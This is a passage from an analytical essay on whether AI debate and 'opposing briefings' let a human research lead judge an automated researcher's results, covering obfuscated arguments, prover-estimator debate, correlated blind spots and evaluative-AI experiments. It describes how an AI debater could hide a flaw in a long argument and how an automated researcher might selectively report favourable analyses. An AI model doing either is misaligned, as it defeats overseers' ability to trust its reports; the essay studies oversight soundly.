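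Carro and colleagues found that voting helped people but did not reliably help AI judges. Still, their results with AI panels give the lead some reason to pick voters with different backgrounds. When copies of the same model deliberated, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the right answer were more confident. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

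### An error that nobody can find

So far the opponent has at least been able to find the flaw in the other side's case. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that this isn't always possible. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate.

Suppose the explainer defending the new training method uses a 100-step derivation to argue that the method reduces deception in models generally. One step is wrong, and the lead has time to check only three.

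Without an opponent, the lead picks three steps at random and has a 3% chance of hitting the bad one. If all three are fine, the lead has learned almost nothing. Starting from 50%, the probability that the derivation is sound rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.97}\approx 50.8\%$$

Lying is harder than refuting a lie when the opponent knows where the error is. The opponent names step 57, the lead checks that step, and the argument fails with two checks left.

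But if the opponent doesn't know either, the lead is back to 3%. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, and can insist that there must be an error somewhere. That doesn't help much, because an explainer assigned to attack a sound derivation could say the same.

The opponent could narrow the search by asking which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on. Seven splits can narrow 100 steps to one. An opponent that picks the correct half 90% of the time at each split finds the error about 48% of the time, since $0.9^7\approx 0.48$. An opponent that can only guess finds it about 1% of the time.

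The lead also cannot reject every argument that is too long to check. Sound research depends on long chains of steps too, so this rule would reject good methods along with bad ones.

Hiding a flaw can take far less work than finding it. A debater with a computer can quickly multiply two secret 300-digit primes, one of which ends in 7, and then build an argument on the false claim that the product has no prime factor ending in 7. Refuting that claim directly means factoring the product, which no known method can feasibly do on ordinary computers. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions similar subclaims from number theory. Flaws can also be hidden without dishonesty. For example, an automated researcher that tries many analyses and reports the most favourable one can hide an error by accident.

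No experiment has measured how often this happens in briefings for people, but AI judges tend to miss flaws more often than they imagine them. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Critics invented objections less often, at rates of 0.8–1.7% on the visual puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on the programming problems. These critics were free to agree with the answer, so an explainer assigned to attack it would probably invent more.

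### Giving both sides the same procedure

The 2018 proposal for debate relied on perfect play, which could require an honest debater to do an impossible amount of computation. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question. It consists of many steps, each simple enough for a person to judge.
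2. The defender carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
3. The attacker carries out the same procedure and compares the two records.
4. If the records lead to different conclusions, there must be an earliest step at which they differ. The attacker names that step.
5. The judge checks it and rules for whichever side got it right.

Whether a derivation has 100 steps or 10,000, each explainer does every step and the lead does only one. The attacker can always find the error because it has its own correct record to compare with.

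The theorem assumes that a suitable procedure exists and that an honest debater can finish it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It also assumes that the judge gets single steps right. Where steps call for uncertain human judgments, small changes in those judgments must not drastically change the final answer.

Part of the lead's problem fits these assumptions. The automated researcher's training and scoring are computer programs, so an attacker with access to the code and data could rerun them and identify the stage where the numbers stop matching. This could settle whether the reported score is correct, but not whether a good score means that the method will reduce deception in other models, because there is no agreed procedure for making that inference. The defender chooses its own argument for it, and the attacker has no correct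 version to compare that argument with.

### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a protocol for arguments of this kind. It replaces the two advocates with a *prover*, which makes the argument, and an *estimator*, which estimates how likely each part is to be true. Guan and Hou describe the sequence.

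1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that would together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks the one where it thinks the estimator is most wrong.
4. That claim becomes the new subject, and the prover breaks it down in turn.
5. When a claim is simple enough, the judge checks it. The prover gains if the estimator's probabilities were wrong, and the estimator gains if they were accurate.

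Unlike the attacker in an ordinary debate, the estimator does not have to find the flaw to keep a bad argument from winning. In the 100-step derivation, it knows that a step is probably wrong but not which one, so it gives every step 99%. If we treat the steps as independent, the probability that they all hold is $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$, so the estimator has no reason to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover must show that some of the probabilities are too low. But if the prover doesn't know where the error is either, the steps it picks will be right about 99 times in 100, as the estimator predicted, so it can't show this.

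A sound argument can also lose under this protocol. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, but an overcautious estimator gives each one a 99% chance of being correct. The conclusion again gets only 37%, although each probability is just one point too low. Even if 1% of such steps were wrong, it would take about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. With only three checks, the lead cannot tell whether the estimator is being careful or unfair.

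For this reason, the theorem assumes *stability*: small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. A long chain is about as unstable as an argument can be. If the defender instead offers five independent lines of evidence, each 90% reliable, and the conclusion follows if at least three hold, its probability is 99.1%. If an overcautious estimator lowers each line to 89%, the conclusion only falls to 98.9%. The theorem covers only claims that have a stable argument, and some true claims may have none.

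Under this condition, an honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. According to Guan and Hou, the guarantees also require that the claim can be broken down, in a manageable number of rounds, into pieces the judge gets right, and that the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover's strategy.

Neither protocol appears to have been tested with human judges. Guan and Hou tried the prover-estimator protocol with AI models, using questions about the QuALITY stories. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to act as prover and estimator, and used GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 to check the final claims. The training failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed its behaviour. After training, the three-billion-parameter prover broke claims into pieces that had little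 to do with them, and its estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou call this failure structural and attribute it to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training. But they also list the small models and short debates as likely causes, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. It also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's ability to handle obfuscation remains untested.

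Even without the full protocol, the lead could ask the defender for several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain, and ask the attacker for a probability on each. In a long chain, the probability given for each step would have to be extremely accurate. If steps rated at 99% are really right 97% of the time, a conclusion that depends on 100 of them has about a 5% chance of being right, instead of the 37% implied by the ratings.

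## What does the decision-maker still take on trust?

The research lead can check a few steps of an argument and has to take the rest from the explainers. Philosophers were studying people in this position long before AI systems could write briefings. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert relies blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed. He imagined a *novice*, someone with no usable opinion of their own in a field, who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence that could justify trusting one expert more than the other:

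1. the arguments that each expert makes, including replies to the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. signs of interests or biases
5. the experts' track records

The lead knows more than Goldman's novice does, but nobody can become an expert on 1,601 training runs in an afternoon.

### Which evidence a briefing provides

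Goldman's experts hold the views they defend, and one may know more than the other. In an opposing briefing, the sides are assigned at random and both explainers may run on the same model, so the judge has much less to compare.

| Kind of evidence | Two human experts | Two AI explainers with assigned sides |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The novice hears or reads them. | The judge reads them, and they are the main evidence. |
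| Agreement | Other experts support one side or the other. | Other models can give an opinion, but copies of the same model add little. |
| Appraisals | One expert may have better credentials. | Test scores describe the model, so they are the same for both sides. |
| Interests | One expert may have a reason to mislead. | Each explainer has to defend its side, and a bias that both share is hard to see. |
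| Track record | One expert may have been right more often. | An explainer that argues each side equally often defends the right one about half the time. |

Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs to show how interests affect conclusions. Researchers funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of their studies, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. An explainer assigned to defend a result always reaches a favourable conclusion.

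Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field more serious than one caused by financial interest, because other experts and appraisers will share it, leaving the novice with no unbiased person to ask. A company could create this problem by accident if it ran the automated researcher and both explainers on the same model. The same weaknesses could then affect the research, the defence of it and the attack on it.

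Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. For example, ordinary people can't work out when the next eclipse will be, but they can see whether it arrives on the predicted day. The lead could therefore keep a record for the whole procedure by counting how often verdicts based on opposing briefings turn out to be right.

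Some outcomes would be hard to interpret, however. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) uses the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but you don't know whether you needed new ones. Similarly, if the lead approves a method and the next model turns out to be honest, it might have been honest without the method. The lead will also learn little about the methods they rejected, unless somebody tests them anyway.

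### Following an argument or judging a performance

Goldman describes two ways a novice can learn from an expert's argument. In *direct* justification, the novice has good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In *indirect* justification, the novice cannot assess the premises but can see that one expert argued better, and infers that this expert probably knows more and so is more likely to be right.

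Suppose the attacker tells the lead that the training data contains questions copied from the test. If the lead searches the data and finds them, she has direct justification for believing the claim. If the lead cannot follow a dispute about statistics but notices that the defender never answered the attacker's main objection, any justification is indirect.

In Goldman's example, one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence from a second expert, who never manages to rebut anything in return. Goldman calls this an indicator of expertise, though not a conclusive one. He does not mean that the novice should reward debating skill, and he trusts quick and smooth answers much less because coaching can produce them.

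His indirect route does not work in the usual way when both explainers run on the same model. Neither is the greater expert, so the lead cannot judge from their performance which one knows more. A better performance may still be a sign that one side was easier to defend, perhaps because it was true. Debate relies on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a lead who uses the indirect route has to assume that this holds for the question at hand.

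Levy thinks Goldman's criteria cannot help a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust. A well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who is not skilled at debating, so a good performance shows rhetorical skill and familiarity with the subject. To judge a rebuttal, the novice needs some of the expertise they lack. Levy compares this with *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert judges questions outside their own field, and he considers a novice's verdict at least as unreliable.

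He accepts that people use the criteria, but says they use them only to extend trust they already have. Whether someone trusts a degree, for example, depends on whether they already trust the university that granted it. Similarly, a lead who trusts the company that made the explainers may accept that company's tests as proof that its models argue well.

Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes such as the one over climate change, where both sides have skilled speakers and impressive credentials. He points out that people have usually settled the easy disputes already, whereas an opposing briefing creates a dispute about every question, even one with an obvious answer. The weaker case should often be easier to spot in a briefing than in the disputes Levy discusses. He also notes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch,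 since the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. If both explainers accept that the test data was clean, for example, the lead can concentrate on whether the score was lucky, but is then trusting that the explainers are right about the data.

### What an unanswered claim is worth

The lead relies on the same kind of agreement whenever one explainer makes a claim and the other leaves it unanswered. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone has had a chance to answer it. Let $u$ be the probability that a true claim goes unanswered, and $m$ the probability that a false one does. By Bayes' rule,

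$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{unanswered})=\frac{\pi u}{\pi u+(1-\pi)m}$$

Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true before the opponent responds, and the opponent leaves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones unanswered. The probability that an unanswered claim is true is then $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=80\%$. If both models share a blind spot and the opponent leaves 70% of false claims unanswered, that probability is only $0.4/(0.4+0.35)\approx 53\%$. The lead then learns almost nothing from the lack of an answer, although the briefing may read exactly the same.

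The difference grows when a conclusion depends on several unanswered claims. If it depends on three, and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 51% with the first opponent and 15% with the second.

The lead cannot observe $m$, the share of false claims that the opponent misses. Suppose the opponent answers 20% of true claims, and about 75% of all claims in a series of briefings go unanswered. Half the claims might be true, with the opponent missing 70% of the false ones, or 92% might be true, with the opponent missing only 20% of the false ones. An unanswered claim would be 53% likely to be true in the first case and 98% likely in the second, but the lead could not tell the cases apart by counting replies.

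A company could estimate $m$ by inserting false claims into practice cases and counting how many the opponent misses. If it missed 14 out of 20, the true miss rate could be from about 46% to 88%. An unanswered claim that started with a 50% chance of being true would then end at 64% if the miss rate were at the bottom of that range, and 48% if it were at the top. Even a test this small would give the lead reason not to read much into the opponent's silence. A low miss rate would be less informative, because planted errors may be easier to find than the ones the models tend to make themselves.

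### When the opponent is a copy

Goldman raises a similar problem about counting experts. A guru may have thousands of followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion, even if the guru is usually right. To show why, let $X$ stand for the first expert accepting a hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ for the second expert accepting it too. The strength of their combined support is

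$$\frac{P(X, Y\mid H)}{P(X, Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

The last fraction measures how much support for $H$ the second expert's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with the first expert whether $H$ is true or false, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 for someone who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. The second expert's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong.

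If we treat an explainer's silence as agreement with a claim, the last fraction is $u/m$. In the example above, it falls from 4 to about 1.14 when the models share a blind spot.

Two copies of a model can have this problem without ever seeing each other's work. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide for themselves, without giving in to one another, from experts who bring different knowledge and skills. He compares ten identical experts who each decide alone to checking the same evidence ten times. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote each turn separately but were copies of the same model.

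Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Choosing models from different companies to argue the two sides may therefore help less than it seems to.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the defender's false claims are honest mistakes and that each explainer, working alone, would overlook 20% of such errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between what the two overlook, the opponent misses an error that the defender has already overlooked with probability

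$$m=0.2+0.8\rho$$

The last column of the table again assumes that claims start at 50% and that true ones go unanswered 80% of the time.

| Correlation between oversights | False claims the opponent misses | Chance that an unanswered claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 57% |
| 0.625 | 70% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 44% |

In the bottom row, the opponent objects to a fifth of the true claims and none of the false ones, so a claim that draws no objection is slightly less likely to be true than it was before the opponent responded.

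The calculation applies to mistakes, not lies. If the defender makes a false claim to win and can detect that it is false, a copy of the same model probably can too. Using one model for both sides may therefore work well against lies but badly against errors that the model doesn't detect.

But similarity is not always harmful. Wright makes this point against a proof by Finnur Dellsén, who argued in 2020 that agreement among more independent experts is more reliable. Experts who depend on one another agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on true claims or false ones. According to Wright, Dellsén's proof works only because it assumes that the extra agreement is never on true claims. Two explainers who share good knowledge of statistics, for example, will make fewer mistaken objections to each other's statistics, which raises $u$. The lead needs to know how $u$ compares with $m$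 and can't learn this by counting the models involved.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing, and defends counting experts in some cases. For example, a follower's opinion might count if the follower compared several leaders and chose the most reliable. But two copies of a model did not choose each other, so this reason for counting both doesn't apply.

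### When rivals reveal the whole truth

Even explainers who know different things may not tell the judge what they know. Economists have studied when competition leads parties to reveal information, using models in which each party wants a particular decision. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one. They find that whether competition reveals the information depends on the decision-maker as well as the parties.

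A decision-maker may not need competition if they think strategically and know which facts matter and what the parties want. Suppose the automated researcher reports only three tests, but the lead knows it ran five. If the lead assumes that the other two went badly, the researcher gains nothing by hiding them.

A lead who doesn't know how many tests there were cannot reason this way. For decision-makers who are uninformed or unsophisticated, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision-maker to know the subject or think strategically. In the example, an attacker who wants the method rejected will report the two missing tests. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and what they call "a sophisticated skepticism". (They also found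 that competition can be enough if the decision-maker wants to benefit the parties, but the lead isn't trying to benefit the explainers.)

According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who extended this work, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

The result sounds like a strong argument for opposing briefings, since the two sides want opposite verdicts. But each of its assumptions can fail.

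A program can check that a line appears in the training log, but not an explainer's claim that a held-out score will carry over to other models. When misreporting isn't too difficult or risky for the parties, a decision-maker may receive two conflicting accounts and choose the wrong one.

The decision-maker has to trust that the attacker and defender have equal ability and access. The attacker can report the two missing tests only if it can find them. If the automated researcher also acts as the defender, it may know what happened during the 48 hours of work, while the attacker has to reconstruct it from whatever logs the researcher left. Giving both sides the same files and the same time would help, but both could still explain the work badly.

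The decision-maker has to trust that the two explainers really oppose each other. A prompt can tell two copies of a model to disagree, but their training may still have given them the same tendencies. If training has made the model reluctant to criticise its developer's methods, both explainers might leave out the same embarrassing fact. Neither would then have the incentive to reveal it that Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition requires.

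Even two sincere opponents may have no reason to mention a fact that the lead needs. Suppose the tests are too noisy to show whether the method works. The defender has no reason to admit this, and neither does an attacker who has to prove that the method fails. But if the lead will reject any method that the defender cannot show to work, the attacker wins by exposing the noise. The lead should therefore state before the briefing who has the burden of proof.

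### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against a proposal whatever they think of it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people produced more and better solutions when they heard from someone who really disagreed than when they heard from a devil's advocate. The dissenters were human, and the study measured the solutions people came up with, not how accurately they chose between two answers.

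The difference has at least two possible explanations. People may take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker has to make it. A devil's advocate also has to look for a reason to disagree and may settle for a weak one, while a sincere dissenter already has a reason. Reingold and colleagues found a related pattern with AI. People over-relied less on a classifier when a second classifier disagreed with it than when the first one alone gave reasons on both sides.

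It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model, but an organisation can approximate it by asking several models for their own answers before assigning sides, then giving the case against to one that answered "no". If every model answered "yes", the organisation could tell the decision-maker this in the briefing and still include a case against, written by a model assigned to that side.

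### Who chose the question?

The explainers argue about a question that somebody else wrote, and its wording can affect the verdict before either of them begins. Suppose the lead gives a 40% chance that a training method works in all models, 40% that it works only in some, and 20% that it works in none. If the briefing offers only "all" and "none", the lead assumes one of them must be true, and the arguments are equally strong, then the lead's probability for "all" will rise from 40% to 67% solely because the middle answer was left out.

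The experiments gave judges the same kind of restricted choice. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect with the most net "guilty" votes on the website and left the others out. The judges had not read the story, so they could not discover a better suspect or an important clue that neither side mentioned. Carro and colleagues also wrote both statements that their debaters defended.

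These choices make sense in an experiment but are harder to justify in a real decision, where nobody knows whether the list contains the right answer. The person who orders the briefing may also want the method approved. They could make the defender's job much easier by asking whether the method "reduces deception in at least one new model" instead of whether it "reduces deception in new models generally".

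The selection starts even earlier, when somebody decides which results deserve a briefing. If the lead reads only about the method that scored best out of roughly 150, even a fair debate about it won't reveal a better method that scored slightly lower through bad luck. The lead could reduce this problem by writing the question personally, asking both explainers to propose a missing answer before they argue, and requesting a list of the results that didn't get a briefing.

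### Four tests of independent judgment

Independent judgment happens partly in the judge's mind, but it should leave signs that other people can observe. The following tests check for these signs.

1. **The verdict tracks the evidence.** Give a second group of judges the same briefing with one important fact reversed, and their verdicts should move. None of the human experiments described so far did this, although judges who read a debate corrected more wrong answers than they abandoned right ones.
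2. **The verdict survives a change of order and style.** Reverse the speaking order or remove the jargon, and the verdicts should stay about the same. In the detective debates, changes in presentation shifted the verdicts.
3. **The judge can explain the verdict without mentioning who won.** "The training data contains test questions" passes, and "the attacker had an answer for everything" does not. In one detective story, most judges cited physical evidence.
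4. **The verdict can be "neither".** The judge should be able to reject both answers or say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Most experiments required a choice between two answers, but when Parrish and colleagues paid judges to abstain unless they were fairly sure, wrong answers became less common.

The first two tests require many judges. For example, a company would need roughly 390 people for each version of a briefing to reliably detect a ten-point change in verdicts. It could use practice questions to test its briefing format this way, but it couldn't tell whether one lead's verdict on one method would have changed. For a single decision, the lead could give a colleague the same briefing in the opposite order. If they reached different verdicts, the order might be the reason, but they might also have disagreed after reading it in the same order.

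A judge can also pass some of the tests for the wrong reasons. Order and style won't affect someone who ignores the briefing and keeps their first opinion, but that person will fail the first test. Someone who is good at justifying decisions may pass the third test even after choosing the more confident explainer. People often find reasons after they have made up their minds, so the lead should note which facts matter most before giving a verdict.

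A judge who passes all four tests may still depend on the explainers. If neither explainer finds the flaw in the training data, the lead's verdict can follow the evidence in the briefing perfectly and still be wrong. The tests can show whether the judge is responding to the evidence or to its presentation, but not what evidence is missing from the briefing.

### Is it enough to trust the procedure?

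The case for trusting the procedure begins with the fact that everyone depends on other people. Levy points out that scientists often cannot repeat their co-authors' work and have to trust them to do it carefully. A biologist may accept a theory from another part of biology because experts in that area accept it. If independent judgment required checking everything personally, hardly any scientist would have it.

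Goldman's reply to Hardwig supports the same view. The lead may lack the explainer's reasons for a conclusion but still have good reasons to think the procedure produces correct conclusions. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it did well in a randomised trial has not examined the trial's patients, but knows that random assignment removes a common source of error and that similar trials have a good record. The lead could know similar things about an opposing briefing, for example that both sides saw the same files, that a program checked the quotations and that past verdicts usually held up. Accepting a verdict for these reasons would be a considered judgment about the procedure, and the lead would withdraw it if the record got worse.

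The case against opposing briefings is that they may only change what the decision-maker takes on trust. Instead of trusting a single adviser's answer, which they can't check, they trust that either model would have caught the other's mistakes, which they usually can't check either. A thorough debate with no obvious gaps is the most reassuring kind, but two models with the same blind spot can produce one. The decision-maker may then be more confident than they would have been with a single adviser, without having a better reason to be.

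A good track record would not fully answer this objection. People can score past verdicts only where they later discovered the truth, so an error that neither the models nor the staff can recognise may never appear in the record. Randomised trials have an advantage because patients' health is an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's arguments. Unless the company tests the method on new models and measures what they do, its record of briefings may mostly show that its staff and its AI systems agree.

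Much therefore depends on whether someone outside the briefing has measured how often the opponent misses errors on similar questions. If so, it can be reasonable for the lead to trust the procedure even without following every argument. But a single AI adviser with an equally good record would deserve the same trust. If the record is what justifies the lead's trust, having two sides is useful only because it makes the procedure more accurate.

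A second explainer can also help, whatever its record, by directing the lead to evidence they can check themselves. Even an attacker that has been wrong in nine briefings out of ten can point to a file in which the training examples match the test questions, and the lead can open the file and compare them.

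## Would evidence for and against, without advocates, leave more of the judgment to the human?

The explainers in an opposing briefing choose evidence that helps their side win. A system could instead give the evidence for and against each possible answer without arguing for any of them. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposes this approach, called *evaluative AI*, for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to think. The person picks a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it without recommending an answer.

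Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering, tells you what counts for and against it, and never gives you an answer. In a survey at one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This preference doesn't show that Prudence is more useful, and Miller cites research in which people least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

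In his example, a doctor has to diagnose a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can look at melanoma in the same way before making the diagnosis.

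### What the person decides

An opposing briefing starts from a fixed question with two possible answers. With evaluative AI, the research lead could start with the hypothesis that the method works in all models, find the evidence for it weak, and move on to the hypothesis that it works only in small ones.

A machine selects the evidence in both formats, but in evaluative AI a single system selects all of it, with no opponent to bring up what was left out. That system may also narrow down the hypotheses. If the right diagnosis is one of the four that Miller's system doesn't highlight, the doctor has to think of it unprompted.

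The person weighs the evidence with or without advocates, though in a debate the advocates also argue about how much each fact should count. Ordinary explainable AI leaves the person less to do. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend", meaning that the system has already weighed the evidence and the person can only react.

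### Putting a number on the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an evaluative system around the *weight of evidence*, which measures how strongly an observation $e$ supports a hypothesis $h$:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h\mid e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}$$

The fraction divides the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The logarithm of this fraction is positive when the observation supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. By Bayes' rule, this logarithm is the amount that the observation adds to the log-odds of the hypothesis.

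Suppose the lead gives a 60% chance that the training method reduces deception in new models, which is a log-odds of $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. The method did well on the held-out test. If that result has an 80% chance when a method works and a 40% chance when it doesn't, its weight is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The training data also looks like the test. If that similarity has a 20% chance when a method works and a 60% chance when it doesn't, its weight is $\ln\frac{1}{3}\approx -1.10$. The two weights add up to about −0.41, which lowers the lead's estimate from 60% to 50%.

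Adding the weights like this assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether the method works. They may not be, since training data that looks like the test could also have caused the good held-out score.

Le and colleagues point out that, if all the hypotheses start out equally likely, a system can make its prediction by choosing the one with the highest total weight of evidence. A person who adds up the displayed weights will therefore arrive at the answer the system withheld. But the person can still disagree with individual weights. For example, a doctor who sees that the system has given a high weight to dense hair around a lesion can ignore that evidence.

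The probabilities also need a source. Le and colleagues estimated theirs from records of house sales. The lead has no comparable record of which training methods worked in new models and which didn't, so the weights would be a person's or model's guesses.

### Two experiments with different results

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high, based on six features such as age and location. The AI was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model. One group saw its prediction and the weight of evidence for that prediction. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group, called the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three prices without a prediction.

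| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance: agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance: disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than the group that saw the prediction (p = 0.016), although always reporting 50% confidence would have given a score of 0.25. The evaluative group's over-reliance was about 21 points lower, and its under-reliance was about 7 points higher (p = 0.001).

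Hiding the prediction probably explains the fall in over-reliance, because over-reliance was just as low in the second group, which saw evidence for only one price. But that group rejected many more right answers. With no label, people could not easily tell which price the evidence supported, and they often ignored it. Showing the evidence for every price seems to have prevented some of those rejections.

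Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, the same rate as in a consultancy. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price instead, the evaluative format would give higher accuracy only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. Some people probably chose the other wrong price, so the break-even point is likely lower.

In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained their choices. The evaluative group mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. But for one expensive house, every feature counted in favour of a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, so everyone followed the evidence and chose the wrong price.

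*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. The AI was a simple statistical model (a logistic regression), and GPT-4o put its evidence into words. The evaluative group had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against.

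| What people saw | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, shown at once | 0.185 |
| No AI help | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences were not significant overall (p = 0.154), so the evaluative group may have come last by chance. But the result does not suggest that evidence on request works better than no help.

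The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so they showed only that evidence for every option worked better than a recommendation, which doesn't establish that it worked better than no AI. Their model was also wrong half the time, while Kornowicz's was right for 15 of the 20 individuals in his sample, so following it would lead to fewer errors. Le and colleagues also kept the evidence on the screen, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to open it, and 34 of the 91 in his evaluative group did not always open both sides.

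Kornowicz also found signs that people think less for themselves even when the AI gives no recommendation. When he asked participants how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% of the evaluative group.

### Will people look at the evidence?

Miller acknowledged that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found more interest in evidence than this concern might suggest. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, along with verdicts from the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, half of which were wrong. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could open two evidence documents on the same page.

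Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, which linked to outside websites instead, only 10–28% of people clicked on the links. Written explanations made people less thorough. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one. A well-written case in a briefing might likewise stop the lead from opening the logs.

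When Warren and colleagues piloted their task, they asked people whether each claim was true. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI's verdict. This suggests that people can manage without an explainer when the evidence is short and close at hand. Si and colleagues' 2023 fact-checking experiment also found that passages alone helped people about as much as explanations for both sides.

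However, participants who opened a document did not necessarily assess it. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants trusted a document more just because it contained statistics. The lead also has far more than two documents, so someone or something has to choose what the lead sees.

### How much evidence is enough?

A recommendation may change the standard of proof that people apply, even if their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this with word puzzles. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and the rest had different kinds of help from GPT-4, whose answers were 70% accurate.

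The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell real themes from false ones, $d'$, from the amount of evidence the person demands, $c$:

$$d' = Z(H)-Z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is how often the person accepts a theme that is present, $F$ is how often they accept one that is absent, and $Z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a $d'$ of about 1 and a $c$ of 0. Someone who accepts 50% and 16% has the same $d'$ but a $c$ of about 0.5. Both people are equally good at telling real themes from false ones, but the second demands more evidence and so misses more real themes.

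Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation demanded less evidence than people without AI. The difference was 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 with a recommendation and the chance to explore other interpretations. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this effect.

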